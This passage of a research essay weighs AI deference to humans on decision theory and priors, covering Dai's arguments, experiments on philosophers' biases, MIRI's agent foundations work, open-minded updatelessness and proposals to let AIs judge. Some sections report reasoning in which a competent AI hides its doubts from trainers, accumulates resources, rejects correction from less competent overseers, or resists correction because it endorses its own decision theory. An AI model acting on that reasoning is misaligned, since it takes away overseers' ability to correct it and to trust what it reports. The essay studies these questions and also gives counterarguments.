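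- **AIs are corrigible to their users**, and enough users care about philosophy to get it right eventually. Dai expects competition to push companies into giving users what they ask for, including careless users. If the AIs answer to the companies instead, that much power may corrupt the people who run them. And if a question can distort the judgment of the person who hears it, a corrigible AI that needs to ask has no obviously safe course.

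The first of these routes amounts to fixed settings, and the last three all rely on human judgment in some form.

Another commenter, Shmi, calls this an argument from lack of imagination. Dai replies that he never claimed the list was complete, and that if people look for a solution for some time and every plausible approach seems difficult, this is evidence that the problem is difficult. Shmi grants that but offers a hopeful example. Soviet physicists rejected a whole approach to quantum theory for years because its mathematics had an apparently fatal flaw. Other physicists worked around the flaw and produced the most precise theory in physics, although it remains mathematically inconsistent. Perhaps AI designers can also do well without resolving every philosophical difficulty. The comparison is less helpful for decision theory, because physicists could measure how well their flawed theory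 worked, while the two sides in Newcomb's problem don't agree on what it means for a decision theory to work well.

### Taking correction from worse judges

Dai later identified another problem with deference, in *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*. Besides a lasting pause in AI development, his main hope had been for AIs that were both aligned with humans and very good at philosophy. He now doubts that one AI can easily be both.

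His reasoning starts from metaethics, the study of what values and moral claims are. Nobody has solved it, so a competent philosopher, human or AI, should be uncertain about it. On several views that such a philosopher can't rule out, serving human wishes would sometimes be wrong. If there are objective moral truths, for example, an AI should presumably follow them when they conflict with what people want, and people who are bad at philosophy will probably want some of the wrong things. An AI that takes this possibility seriously can't be certain that it should serve humans. Dai thinks a competent person this uncertain about morality would accumulate generally useful resources, avoid possible moral catastrophes, and decide how to use the resources only after solving moral philosophy. He expects a competent AI to draw the same conclusion about itself.

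Training might hide this conflict without removing it. If developers reward an AI for loyalty, it may adopt whatever philosophical view makes loyalty seem unproblematic, such as the view that there are no moral truths, and avoid any reasoning that casts doubt on that view. Or it may keep its doubts and conceal them. Either way, people would have less reason to trust what it says about philosophy.

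Corrigibility raises a simpler form of the difficulty, because a corrigible AI would often have to accept correction from people who are wrong about very important matters. Dai finds this hard to justify if the AI is more competent than the people correcting it. Similarly, in Neth's hotel example, the assistant expects to gain less from Alice's veto as it becomes surer of its own estimate.

But an AI could have good reasons to accept correction from someone who is less likely to be right than it is. A civil servant may carry out a court order she thinks is mistaken because the court has the right to decide, and perhaps also because she thinks a country is in trouble if its officials obey only the rulings they agree with. Similarly, a competent AI might recognize that its overseers can't yet distinguish it from an overconfident one, and that the best policy for all AIs in this position is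 to accept correction. Updateless decision theory gives weight to this kind of reason, so an AI's willingness to accept correction for this reason may depend on its decision theory.

A commenter on Dai's post suggests dividing the work among separate systems. Some would do philosophical research without seeing themselves as agents, others would use that research to plan strategy for people or institutions, and the rest would be tools that follow instructions and don't aspire to philosophical competence. The commenter isn't sure whether the conflict would reappear. It would probably be milder, because Dai assumes a design in which an AI's philosophical beliefs can change its motives, and here the research system would have no power to act on its doubts. But if it concluded that the people in charge had the wrong decision theory, either they or the strategic system would have to decide whether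 to believe it. The strategic system would need the philosophical competence that the design was meant to keep away from power, while leaving the decision to people would mean relying on their judgment again.

### Experiments on professional philosophers

In the early 2000s, researchers began to find that people's verdicts on philosophical thought experiments vary with things that should be irrelevant, such as the order in which they read the cases. The participants were mostly American undergraduates, so philosophers could reply that trained experts would do better. Horvath (2022), in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, calls this "expertise defense" the most popular response to the experiments.

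Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether philosophers' moral judgments depend on the order in which they read the scenarios. They used several kinds of scenario, including the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In the Switch case, you can divert it onto a side-track, where it will kill one person. In the Push case, you can stop it only by pushing a man into its path. People who read Push first usually condemn pushing the man, and then tend to condemn flipping the switch too. People who read Switch first are more likely to accept flipping the switch, but still condemn pushing the man. Order affected professional philosophers about as much as it affected the two comparison groups.

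The order of the scenarios also seemed to influence which general principles philosophers accepted. The Doctrine of the Double Effect holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good outcome than as a foreseen side effect, which would explain why pushing is worse than flipping the switch. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after reading Switch first, and 46% after reading Push first. When the researchers ordered two pairs of scenarios to shift opinion in the same direction, endorsement ranged from 70% to 28% depending on the order. Among respondents with a PhD and a specialization or competence in ethics, it ranged from 62% to 29%. Schwitzgebel interprets this to mean that philosophical skill, in cases like these, shows up mostly as skill in finding principles to justify verdicts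 that have other causes.

One reader of his post objected that deriving principles from verdicts on cases is legitimate, and that some philosophers consider it the proper method in ethics. Schwitzgebel answered that the method may sometimes reach the truth, but that philosophers who were consistently applying principles would not change them so easily. If his result were reliable, it would weaken the case for deference, because reflection is supposed to let people use principles to correct their first reactions. But the effect did not clearly reappear in a second study, where 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after reading Switch first and 62% after reading it second, a difference small enough to be chance. That study doesn't refute the earlier finding either, because only 66 of its philosophers took part under conditions close to the original ones.

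The second study is more important because it was designed to give expertise the best chance of reducing bias. In *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and think about how they would respond if the case were described differently. These participants also had to wait 15 seconds before answering. Their median time on the first trolley case was 98 seconds, versus 49 for the others.

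Across all participants, 24% gave Switch and Push the same moral rating if they read Switch first, and 45% did so if they read Push first. When the researchers replaced Push with a case in which the agent drops the man through a trapdoor, the figures were 46% and 70%. Telling participants to reflect made them less likely to rate the two cases alike (39% against 54%), but it did not detectably reduce the influence of order. Being a philosopher did not detectably reduce it either, although the sample was large enough that a modest advantage would very probably have shown up. Ethics specialists shifted more (from 26% to 56%) than other philosophers (from 42% to 52%), though this difference could be due to chance.

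The same participants also chose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 800 people. Program A would save 200 people. Program B had a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Other participants read descriptions of the same programs that gave the number of people who would die, and some read a similar story about a nuclear accident. The table gives the percentage who chose the gamble in the first such case they read.

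| | Wording in terms of deaths | Wording in terms of people saved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 79% | 32% | 47 points |
| Other academics | 83% | 43% | 40 points |

By these figures, at least 47% of philosophers would have answered differently if they had read the other wording. Most of the philosophers already knew about such framing effects, and 13% considered themselves experts on them. The effects were no smaller among those who were familiar with them, claimed expertise, or had a stable opinion beforehand.

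The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that such answers could be rational. If people take "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200", program A does look better under that wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that wording should then have affected the second case each person read just as it affected the first, but answers to the second case shifted toward what the first wording encouraged. Experts should also have known that the numbers were exact. The researchers accept that someone may find another way to defend the answers as rational, but say they were surprised to find no level of expertise that reduced these effects.

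Later evidence is slightly more favorable to philosophers. Horvath and Wiegmann's *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports a preregistered experiment in which moral philosophers and laypeople read five scenarios, each testing a different framing effect. In one, a man on a pier can make a noise that will draw a shark away from five swimmers and toward a fisherman. Participants said whether he should do it, but some read that this would save the swimmers and others that it would kill the fisherman. Across all five scenarios, framing influenced both groups, and the effect was somewhat smaller among philosophers, but not significantly so. When each scenario was analyzed separately, framing clearly influenced philosophers only in the one modeled on the disease problem, but it clearly influenced laypeople in both that scenario and the shark one. Horvath and Wiegmann see this as a real advantage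 for philosophers, though they concede that the shark result would not remain significant after correcting for multiple tests. They also point out that nobody could have predicted by reflection alone which scenarios would show the advantage.

Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) reported that philosophers, like other people, judge an act differently when they imagine doing it themselves than when they imagine someone else doing it. Horvath and Wiegmann found no such effect in either group, so some of the case against philosophers may rest on results that won't replicate. But the disease problem has produced a large effect in both studies that tested philosophers on it.

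A few studies go beyond ethics. In *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011) tested people's knowledge of the free will debate and found that expertise did not remove the influence of extraversion, a partly heritable personality trait, on their judgments. According to Daily Nous' *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases*, philosophers are better than psychology undergraduates at suppressing irrelevant associations of a word, but just as prone to the bias that this skill seems best suited to prevent. Byrd, himself a philosopher, finds that philosophers who make reasoning errors tend toward certain views. If that is right, consulting more philosophers won't necessarily cancel out the errors.

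There is also evidence on the other side. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite one study in which philosophers did unusually well on simple mathematical problems with tempting wrong answers, and another in which philosophy graduate students were much better than schoolteachers and other groups at evaluating arguments and evidence. Rini, in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, objects to using famous cases at all, because philosophers know them and ordinary people don't, so the two groups are not doing the same task. A philosopher might be recalling an old opinion, for example, while a layperson forms a new one. This is a fair criticism of comparing the groups, but it doesn't explain why order and wording influenced the philosophers at all, or why philosophers who didn't know the cases showed effects of a similar size.

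Horvath concludes that expertise in judging cases by intuition is largely a myth. *Philosophical expertise under the microscope* (2020) argues against general verdicts like this and defends philosophers' expertise in one instance. Its advice to examine philosophical expertise one area at a time is especially relevant here, because researchers have hardly examined expertise in decision theory.

### How far the findings apply to decision theory

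Nearly all of these experiments concern moral judgments. Schwitzgebel and Cushman leave it to further research whether philosophers' judgments about non-moral questions, such as those in formal logic, are equally unstable. None of the experiments tested philosophers' judgments about Newcomb's problem or the choice of a prior.

The disease problem comes closest to decision theory, because it is a choice under uncertainty as well as a moral one. Causal and evidential decision theory agree about it, since choosing a program is not evidence about how deadly the disease is. Both require a person to rank the two programs the same way regardless of the wording. Many philosophers violated this requirement, and the dispute between the theories can't explain why, because the theories agree here.

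On the other hand, the problem is designed to be a close call. Each program saves 200 people on average, so someone who cares only about the average number of lives saved has no reason to prefer either and loses nothing by choosing based on the wording. People who err mainly when the options are nearly tied are still worth consulting. In Newcomb's problem, one option is far better than the other by evidential standards, so these results don't show that wording would change many people's minds about it.

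A better test would vary the order of the cases, as the trolley experiments did. Newcomb's problem and the smoking case have a similar structure, just as Switch and Push do, and many people would take one box in the first and smoke in the second. In the trolley experiments, the order changed opinions about Switch more than about Push. By analogy, reading the smoking case first might make people more willing to take both boxes, since people disagree less about smoking. That is only a guess, but the experiment would be cheap to run, and a large effect would be a good reason to distrust intuitions about either case.

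Intuitions may matter less in decision theory than in ethics, though. Horvath defends the view, developed mainly by the philosophers Max Deutsch and Herman Cappelen, that philosophers argue for their verdicts about cases rather than treating intuitions as evidence. If so, experiments on intuitions reveal little about philosophical method. This view fits decision theory fairly well, since both sides in Newcomb's problem argue for their choice. But those arguments need premises, and it is hard to see what supports the premise that only an act's effects should count, except that it seems right. Horvath also cites evidence that irrelevant factors influence reflective people as much as others, which suggests that careful thought is not enough to remove that influence.

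A minute and a half alone with a questionnaire, as in these experiments, is a poor model of idealized reflection, or even of a week's work with an AI assistant. So the experiments are fairly strong evidence against the accuracy of philosophers' immediate verdicts, but much weaker evidence about whether longer reflection would correct them. One reader asked Schwitzgebel what would happen if philosophers learned about order effects and could then reconsider. He didn't know. He thought the knowledge might even strengthen the effect by making people more anxious to be consistent, and that their answers could also stabilize in the wrong place.

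Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that feedback and social support may reduce bias more than reflection does, and cite research on geopolitical forecasting. Forecasters eventually learn whether they were right, but nobody learns whether their answer to Newcomb's problem was right. An AI could more practically ask people each question in several orders and wordings, and treat an answer as unreliable if it changes. This would catch some errors if the AI was not trying to get a particular answer, but someone with the wrong decision theory could easily pass the test by giving the same wrong answer each time.

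### Whether philosophy makes progress

Questionnaires cannot test Dai's claim that opinions diverge without experiments or proofs, because it is about how philosophy goes over decades. The historical record is mixed. Many philosophers used to think that knowledge is justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published a paper with two counterexamples. In a simpler case of the same type, someone reads the correct time from a clock that, unknown to them, stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Their belief is true and they have good reason for it, but it seems wrong to say that they know the time. Horvath notes that philosophers typically consider Gettier's paper one of the greatest successes of reasoning from cases. Philosophers largely agreed that the theory was false, but hundreds of papers and books since then have not brought agreement on what should replace it.

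There are also positive results, including one about rational choice. The philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone who judges probabilities by the evidence they already have should collect more. I. J. Good answered in 1967 with his theorem about free information, and few people would now call the question open for agents that meet the theorem's conditions. But Good settled it with a proof, so the example fits Dai's view that people converge when they can check their ideas.

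Successes like this one are easy to overlook, because a question often stops being called philosophical once people know how to answer it. Physics was part of philosophy until it acquired reliable methods and became a separate field. Philosophers keep the questions for which nobody has such methods, so they would have many unresolved disputes even if they were excellent judges. Timothy Williamson, a philosopher at Oxford, goes further and argues that philosophy is itself a science, and that its methods differ from those of other sciences no more than the other sciences' methods differ from each other. On his view, there is no special reason to expect philosophers to fail.

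One reply, consistent with Dai's argument, is that philosophers lack the feedback other researchers depend on. Engineers who misunderstand electricity soon build something that doesn't work, and mathematicians can check each step of a proof. But a society can hold a false moral view for centuries without anything going visibly wrong for the people who hold it, and an agent with the wrong decision theory may do well until it meets something that can reliably predict its choices. Williamson may be right about the methods but too optimistic about how quickly they expose mistakes.

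The lack of agreement therefore doesn't by itself show that philosophers are bad judges, since good judges also disagree when a question is hard and there is little evidence. But the correct explanation matters a great deal for an AI that defers to human judgment. If the questions are merely hard, more time and better tools should gradually help, and the AI can reasonably wait for people to work out the answers. If people are bad judges, more time may only give them more sophisticated defenses of what they already believed.

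Philosophers have learned a lot about what decision theories imply. Those who favor different theories largely agree about what each one recommends in Newcomb's problem and its variants, but surveys of the profession confirm that they still disagree about which theory to follow. People thus seem fairly good at working out the consequences of a decision theory and much less dependable at choosing one. But a capable AI could work out the consequences without help, so it would mainly need to defer to humans on the choice between theories, where they have made the least progress.

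## The case for fixing a decision theory and a prior in advance

If people are poor at choosing between decision theories, it may be better for them to choose once, slowly and with the help of mathematics, and build the answer into an AI than for the AI to keep consulting them. The research programme closest to this idea belonged to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which in 2013 made the subject its focus under the name agent foundations. Its researchers wanted to understand rational agency well enough to explain, before anyone switched an AI on, why it would choose well and keep doing so. Many of them wanted understanding more than a formula to install, but their arguments also support fixing a decision theory and a prior in advance.

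In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein argue that testing an AI can't provide enough confidence. They describe an evolutionary program that would have designed an oscillating circuit on a simulated circuit board. On real hardware, it instead turned the board's tracks into a makeshift radio that picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers. A very capable AI may also face situations its programmers never imagined, and the programmers would need a theory of good decisions to know in advance how it should act.

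### How blackmail defeats the standard theories

Soares and Fallenstein show that a clever opponent could exploit an AI that followed either EDT or CDT. In their first case, an AI investor thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who has the AI's source code, and can predict it perfectly, finds out whether the scandal is coming. If there is no scandal and the AI would pay, or if there is a scandal and the AI would refuse, the researcher sends the AI a message that asks for $100 million and explains this procedure.

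An AI that follows EDT pays. Once it has the message, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so it compares a loss of $100 million with a loss of $150 million. But the payment does nothing to prevent a scandal, and an AI that would pay gets the message whenever there isn't one. Its average loss is:

0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million

An AI that would refuse gets the message only when the scandal is real. It loses 0.004 × $150 million, or $0.6 million, on average.

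CDT recommends refusing in this case, but a different threat works against an AI that follows CDT. The researcher can release a computer virus that will cost both sides at least $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million within a day. The researcher will release the virus only if the AI is almost certain to pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper than refusing, so the AI pays. The researcher can predict this and releases the virus. If the AI had been sure to refuse, the researcher would not have released the virus and neither side would have lost money.

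### Whether an AI would repair its own decision theory

An intelligent AI might notice these weaknesses and correct them. If so, designers could start it with any reasonable decision theory and leave the improvements to the AI. Soares and Fallenstein reply that the AI would correct only some of the weaknesses, and they use a version of Newcomb's problem to show this.

Suppose an agent that follows CDT can rewrite its own program on Monday. It learns that a predictor who is right 99% of the time will examine it on Tuesday and then fill the boxes. The rewrite would affect what the predictor finds, so CDT takes this effect into account:

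Remaining a two-boxer: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

Becoming a one-boxer: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

The agent therefore rewrites itself to take one box. But if the predictor examined it on Sunday, nothing it does on Monday can change what is in the boxes, and becoming a one-boxer would only lose it $1,000. So the best new program by the agent's own standards takes one box if the predictor examines it after the rewrite and both boxes if the predictor examined it before, even though the two problems are otherwise identical.

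The same thing happens with copies. Suppose an agent is about to be in a prisoner's dilemma with a copy of itself, where each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Before the copying, CDT recommends that the agent rewrite itself so that both will cooperate. After the copying, it no longer does, because it treats the copy's choice as independent. The recommendation changes even though the agent's goals stay the same. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that designers can't just give an AI the right goals and expect it to find the right way of pursuing them.

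An opponent could exploit the date in the agent's program. Suppose the researcher with the virus has stolen the agent's original source code, and the agent can still rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. A commitment to refuse would protect the agent, because the researcher could predict it from the stolen code. But a CDT agent treats the researcher's copy as causally separate from itself, so it concludes that the commitment can't prevent the threat and would only turn a loss of $100 million into a loss of $150 million. On one way of modeling the case, the agent would pay $49 million to avoid having the commitment installed.

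### What stability shows

The agent with the date in its program is reflectively consistent, since it follows the plan that looked best on Monday and would not choose to change it. But an updateless agent that takes one box no matter when the predictor examined it can be reflectively consistent too. The two agents disagree about what to do if the examination was on Sunday, so if there is a right answer, one of them is wrong despite being consistent. Reflective consistency is therefore not enough to make a decision theory correct, and many causal decision theorists deny that a correct theory needs it.

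The example better supports the practical argument for settling decision theory early. An AI that starts with CDT and improves itself won't necessarily end up with the same theory as an AI that starts with a different one. Designers who leave the improvements to the AI still influence the result through the theory they first gave it.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz disputes the programme's standard of success. He reviewed functional decision theory, which Soares developed with MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and which is related to updateless decision theory. Under this theory, an agent should choose as though it were setting the output of its decision algorithm everywhere that algorithm runs. In a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the agent can see the million before choosing. It should still take only the box with the million, according to the theory, because agents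 who would do so usually find a million there. Schwarz thinks it is rational to take both boxes, which guarantees an extra $1,000. Like other two-boxers, he doesn't think the one-boxers' winnings show that they chose rationally.

Designers may not have to settle this dispute. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* attributes much of it to the two sides' different aims, and quotes Christiano making a similar point. A causal decision theorist who would take both boxes herself can agree that an AI should be built to refuse to pay blackmailers, because this will discourage threats. People may therefore be better judges of which agent to build than of which choice is rational. But this agreement fails if a blackmailer has already acted on a prediction of what the designers will build, because a causal decision theorist will then see no benefit in building an AI that refuses.

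There is also no finished decision theory to install. Choosing a policy before seeing the evidence defeats the ordinary virus threat, but not the threat that uses stolen code. Soares and Fallenstein think that to deal with the second threat, an agent has to consider what would follow if its algorithm gave a different output everywhere it runs, including inside a blackmailer's prediction. They had no satisfactory formal account of this reasoning. A deterministic algorithm has only one possible output for a given input, so supposing that it gives another is like supposing that seven is even, and it isn't clear what else one should then suppose to be different.

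### Why every prior looks good to its owner

CDT at least fails its own test in some cases. The same test is much less useful for priors, because a sensible prior and an absurd one can both pass it. Consider again the two people who saw a coin land heads ten times and ended up 91% and 1% confident that it had two heads. Suppose each must state a probability and pay a penalty equal to the square of its distance from the truth, where the truth counts as 1 if the coin has two heads and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes p but states q expects a penalty of:

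p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = p × (1 − p) + (p − q)²

The last term is zero only if she states what she believes. Each of the two therefore expects an extra penalty of (0.91 − 0.01)², or 0.81, for adopting the other's probability, so neither wants to switch. An agent may borrow probabilities from someone it thinks has better evidence, but if the evidence is the same, it will normally judge its own prior best. The fact that an AI would keep its prior is therefore almost no evidence that its designers chose a good one.

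### The universal prior

Designers might hope to avoid a personal choice by using Solomonoff's proposal, often called the universal prior. It treats each hypothesis as a computer program that generates the observations the hypothesis predicts. The agent gives a program of L bits a weight of 2 to the power −L, which is the chance of producing that program by tossing a coin once for each bit. Several programs may express the same hypothesis, but the shortest usually contributes most of the weight:

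Weight of a hypothesis ≈ 2^−(length of its shortest program in bits)

This is a precise form of the idea that simpler explanations are more probable, and it is very sensitive to length. If one hypothesis needs 200 bits and a rival needs 300, the first starts with 2^100 (about 10^30) times the weight of the second.

But the length of a program depends on the programming language. Suppose those were the lengths in language A. Anyone can define a language B in which the single digit 0 runs the 300-bit hypothesis, and any program that begins with 1 runs the rest of its digits as a program in language A. Language B can express everything language A can, and the programs for all the other hypotheses are only one bit longer than they were in A.

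| | First hypothesis | Rival hypothesis | Which starts ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 200 bits | 300 bits | The first, by a factor of about 10^30 |
| Language B | 201 bits | 1 bit | The rival, by a factor of about 10^60 |

Any sensible designer would reject Language B as plainly rigged, but doing so requires some idea of which languages are natural, and that is a judgment about which hypotheses deserve higher prior probability. Ordinary languages also differ. A program that translates one into another can easily take thousands of bits, and each bit can double or halve a hypothesis's relative weight.

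Defenders of the universal prior can fairly reply that the choice of language hardly matters for questions an AI can test many times. The translating program has a fixed length, so switching languages can change the odds only by a limited factor, however complicated the hypotheses are. If one hypothesis predicts every toss of a coin with certainty and its rival gives each toss even odds, every correct prediction doubles the odds in favor of the first, and a hundred correct predictions cancel a 100-bit disadvantage.

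The choice of prior matters permanently if two hypotheses predict the same observations. It can also keep mattering to an updateless agent after the evidence has come in. In counterfactual mugging, the agent is asked for $100 if a coin lands tails, and receives $10,000 if it lands heads, provided it would have paid on tails. An updateless agent that sees tails still uses its original probability of heads, and pays if that was above 1 in 101. If the question is about something less familiar than a coin, two updateless agents whose designers chose different languages for defining the prior could see the same evidence and permanently make opposite choices.

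No computer can calculate the universal prior exactly, so designers would also have to choose an approximation. MIRI had more success with mathematical uncertainty, which was an open problem when Soares and Fallenstein wrote their agenda. MIRI's *Research* describes logical induction, a computable method that gives every statement in a formal language a probability and improves these probabilities over time. The method treats a probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. It guarantees, roughly, that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. But logical induction doesn't combine easily with updateless reasoning, because its early probabilities are crude and an updateless agent would keep relying on them.

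### Locking in a mistake

Fixing a decision theory and a prior in advance still relies on human judgment. People have to choose which decision theory to install, which programming language to use for the prior, and from what moment the agent should be updateless. If philosophers are unreliable about these questions, putting their answers into code doesn't make the answers more reliable. It relies on their judgment at an earlier date, when they know less, and makes their choices harder to undo.

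The stability the programme sought can make this worse. An agent that endorses its own way of deciding will expect changing it to have bad results, so unless the agent is also corrigible, it has a reason to resist correction if people later discover a mistake.

Early judgment has one clear advantage, since an AI that doesn't exist yet can't have influenced it. But deference also needs a few fixed settings, so the difficult decision is how much to fix, and designers can easily fix more than they meant to.

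An example from Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes about the philosophical questions that advanced AIs would face, shows how this might happen. An AI commits itself to doing whatever a maximally wise version of its starting self would have wanted. It has to define "maximally wise" in the terms it has at the time, so it assumes that the wise version would share its set of hypotheses, its principles for choosing priors and its view of what the world is made of. Later it comes to doubt Bayesian reasoning, which represents beliefs as probabilities revised by Bayes' rule, and stops thinking in terms of priors altogether. But its commitment still binds it to do what a wise Bayesian would have wanted, so it has unintentionally locked itself into Bayesianism.

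Human designers could make the same mistake if they wrote today's idea of good reasoning into their definition of reflection. Christiano's alternative also carries this risk, though it is smaller if people can revise their account of reflection as they go.

Competition may push an AI or its designers to commit too soon. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel first can force the other to swerve. For the same reason, AIs that bargain with one another might want to make binding commitments early, before thinking them through carefully.

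### Open-minded updatelessness

Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, propose a middle course in which an "open-minded" agent is updateless but revises its prior when it discovers a possibility it had never thought of. The agent works out what prior it should have had if it had known about the possibility from the start, then follows whichever policy still available to it is best by that prior. In ordinary updating, by contrast, an agent changes its probabilities because evidence favors one known hypothesis over another.

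They illustrate the idea with a game of Chicken between Alice and a driver who can predict her. Alice scores 0 if the other driver swerves and she doesn't, −1 if she swerves while the other drives on, and −10 if they crash. At first she thinks every predictor will swerve if she is certain to drive on, so she decides never to swerve. Then she sees the other driver coming straight at her, and it occurs to her for the first time that some predictors might be crazy and drive on whatever she does.

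A closed-minded Alice ignores this discovery and keeps to her plan. An open-minded Alice works out what probability, p, she should have given to crazy predictors at the outset. Judged from there, the two policies have these expected scores:

Never swerving: −10 × p

Swerving if the other driver doesn't: −1

She should swerve if p is above 1 in 10. If she thinks that crazy and normal predictors should have started out equally likely, her old plan has an expected score of −5, and she swerves.

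A normal predictor can exploit this flexibility. If it knows that Alice will change her mind, it can drive straight at her to make her think of crazy predictors. She then swerves and scores −1, whereas a stubborn Alice would have scored 0 against the same opponent. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both avoid this kind of exploitation and follow the policy that is best by its revised prior. They consider a version that keeps the old plan whenever changing it would let someone exploit the agent, but they think this version puts too much weight on avoiding exploitation. That seems right in this example, since the stubborn policy does badly if crazy predictors are common.

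Their proposal specifies when an agent should revise its prior, but takes the method for choosing the new one as given. One popular rule, called reverse Bayesianism, preserves the ratios between the old probabilities. If Alice thought one hypothesis twice as likely as another, she should still think so after discovering a third. But several philosophers have pointed out that the discovery can be relevant to how the first two compare. The rule also doesn't specify how much probability the new hypothesis should get, and in the game of Chicken, whether Alice swerves depends on that probability.

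A fuller version would let the agent revise its principles for choosing priors as well as its list of hypotheses. DiGiovanni suggests allowing any change that a maximally wise version of the agent would endorse, which would free the AI in his example from its Bayesian commitment. But designers would then need a definition of wisdom that didn't rely on their present assumptions, and he doesn't claim to have one. Macé and colleagues are unsure whether reasonable principles exist for setting priors about logical facts.

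Open-mindedness may not be stable either. Macé and colleagues suggest that an open-minded agent might want to become closed-minded to save computing time, to avoid adopting beliefs it would now reject, or to make its commitments easier for others to predict. An AI built to stay open to correction might therefore remove that openness. Even designers who want to avoid fixing a decision theory and a prior in advance would then have to fix the AI's willingness to revise them.

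Researchers close to this work disagree about how promising it is. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto (2024) thinks it unlikely that a fully satisfactory way of implementing updatelessness exists, or that superintelligent AIs would adopt one automatically. His view draws on work with Demski and on discussions of open-minded updatelessness. Demski (2024) later defended the open-minded version of updateless decision theory in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* and applied it to AI alignment. He starts with a counterfactual mugging repeated on a single coin toss. If each round offers the usual terms, a strict updateless agent that has seen tails keeps paying $100 for the sake of a heads result it knows didn't happen, and after a hundred rounds it has lost $10,000. Such cases are a reason to let an agent reconsider, but one that reconsiders too easily loses the benefit of committing.

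### The programme's present state

Some doubts about the programme are practical and come from how people now build AI. Developers train today's leading systems on large amounts of data rather than writing their reasoning rules by hand, so there is no obvious place to insert a decision theory or a prior. A trained system may roughly follow some decision theory, but perhaps inconsistently, and a formal account of an ideal agent might not help anyone predict its behavior. Supporters can answer that this is a reason to worry about such systems, since nobody has checked how they would respond to blackmail or to copies of themselves. That is a fair point, but it is a better reason to test and train an AI's behavior in these cases than to expect a complete theory in time.

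In June 2024, MIRI (2024) announced that its Agent Foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, increasingly doubted that such research would produce significant results soon enough. MIRI now concentrates on policy and on trying to halt the development of increasingly general AI, and it says that alignment research of all kinds has become a fairly small part of its activities.

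This was mainly a judgment about time, and some people at MIRI still think well of the research. One MIRI employee, speaking personally, called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and credited it with ideas that have become basic to discussions of agency. In the comments on MIRI's announcement, one reader asked why an organization that wanted to pause AI development wouldn't support research that could use the pause. A commenter from MIRI replied that its leaders didn't have enough hope in this line of work to keep supporting it, though the commenter personally thought it was good on balance that the work existed. Another commenter wanted the research to be ready for a period when AI systems could help with it. AI help could speed up the formal work considerably, but people would still need to decide what they wanted a theory to achieve.

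The departing researchers had trouble finding a new institution to host them. A network set up for several of them received only a little funding, according to the same discussion. Work has continued, though, and *Agent Foundations*, a page that collects forum posts on the subject, lists posts from as late as February 2026. Designers who wanted to fix a decision theory and a prior now would have to choose among unfinished candidates, so they would be wise to include a way to replace the ones they chose.

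## The case for letting AI systems judge instead

Improving an AI's decision theory requires judging which theory is better, and AI systems may eventually do this better than people. Bentham's Bulldog, the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, argues along these lines in essays from June and July 2026. He thinks there is a roughly 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. Even if AIs don't find those answers, he thinks they will probably come closer than humans do.

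These estimates concern morality, but he uses Newcomb's problem to illustrate two of his reasons. Philosophy needs little contact with the physical world, so large numbers of capable AIs could make quick progress on the problem. People also seem to have some philosophical knowledge even though evolution never selected for it. Ancestors who would have answered Newcomb's problem correctly didn't have more children as a result. If philosophical ability is a by-product of general intelligence, AIs may acquire it too. Developers can also aim for it directly.

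The comparison with evolution is only as strong as its examples of human knowledge. Bentham's Bulldog mentions that stars continue to exist after they recede beyond the visible universe, and that logical positivism, a once popular theory of meaning, is false. He also claims to know the answer to a disputed puzzle about probability, but invites readers who disagree to substitute their own example. These examples make a fairly good case that people can know things they can't test. They are less persuasive about Newcomb's problem, on which people are still split into two camps.

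The June essay argues that people should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs, but only once there is strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming. The AIs would also need stable preferences and a willingness to change their values for good reasons, and they should already have done well at something smaller, such as running a company. Bentham's Bulldog thinks current models are not coherent enough. He also suggests asking professional philosophers whether the AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans. His plan therefore still relies on human judgment to decide which AIs to trust.

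### A ladder of graders

People can often recognize better philosophy than they can write. Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of the moral philosopher Derek Parfit, whose work many readers can see is very good although they couldn't match it. He proposes to use this gap to build a ladder:

1. Human philosophers design tests of philosophical skill and grade AIs on them. They grade how well an AI reasons, not whether they agree with its conclusions.
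2. Developers modify the AIs to earn higher grades, until the AIs are somewhat better than most philosophers.
3. Those AIs grade the next generation, which grades the one after it, and so on.
4. Developers do this with several different AIs, and people trust the answers on which they converge.

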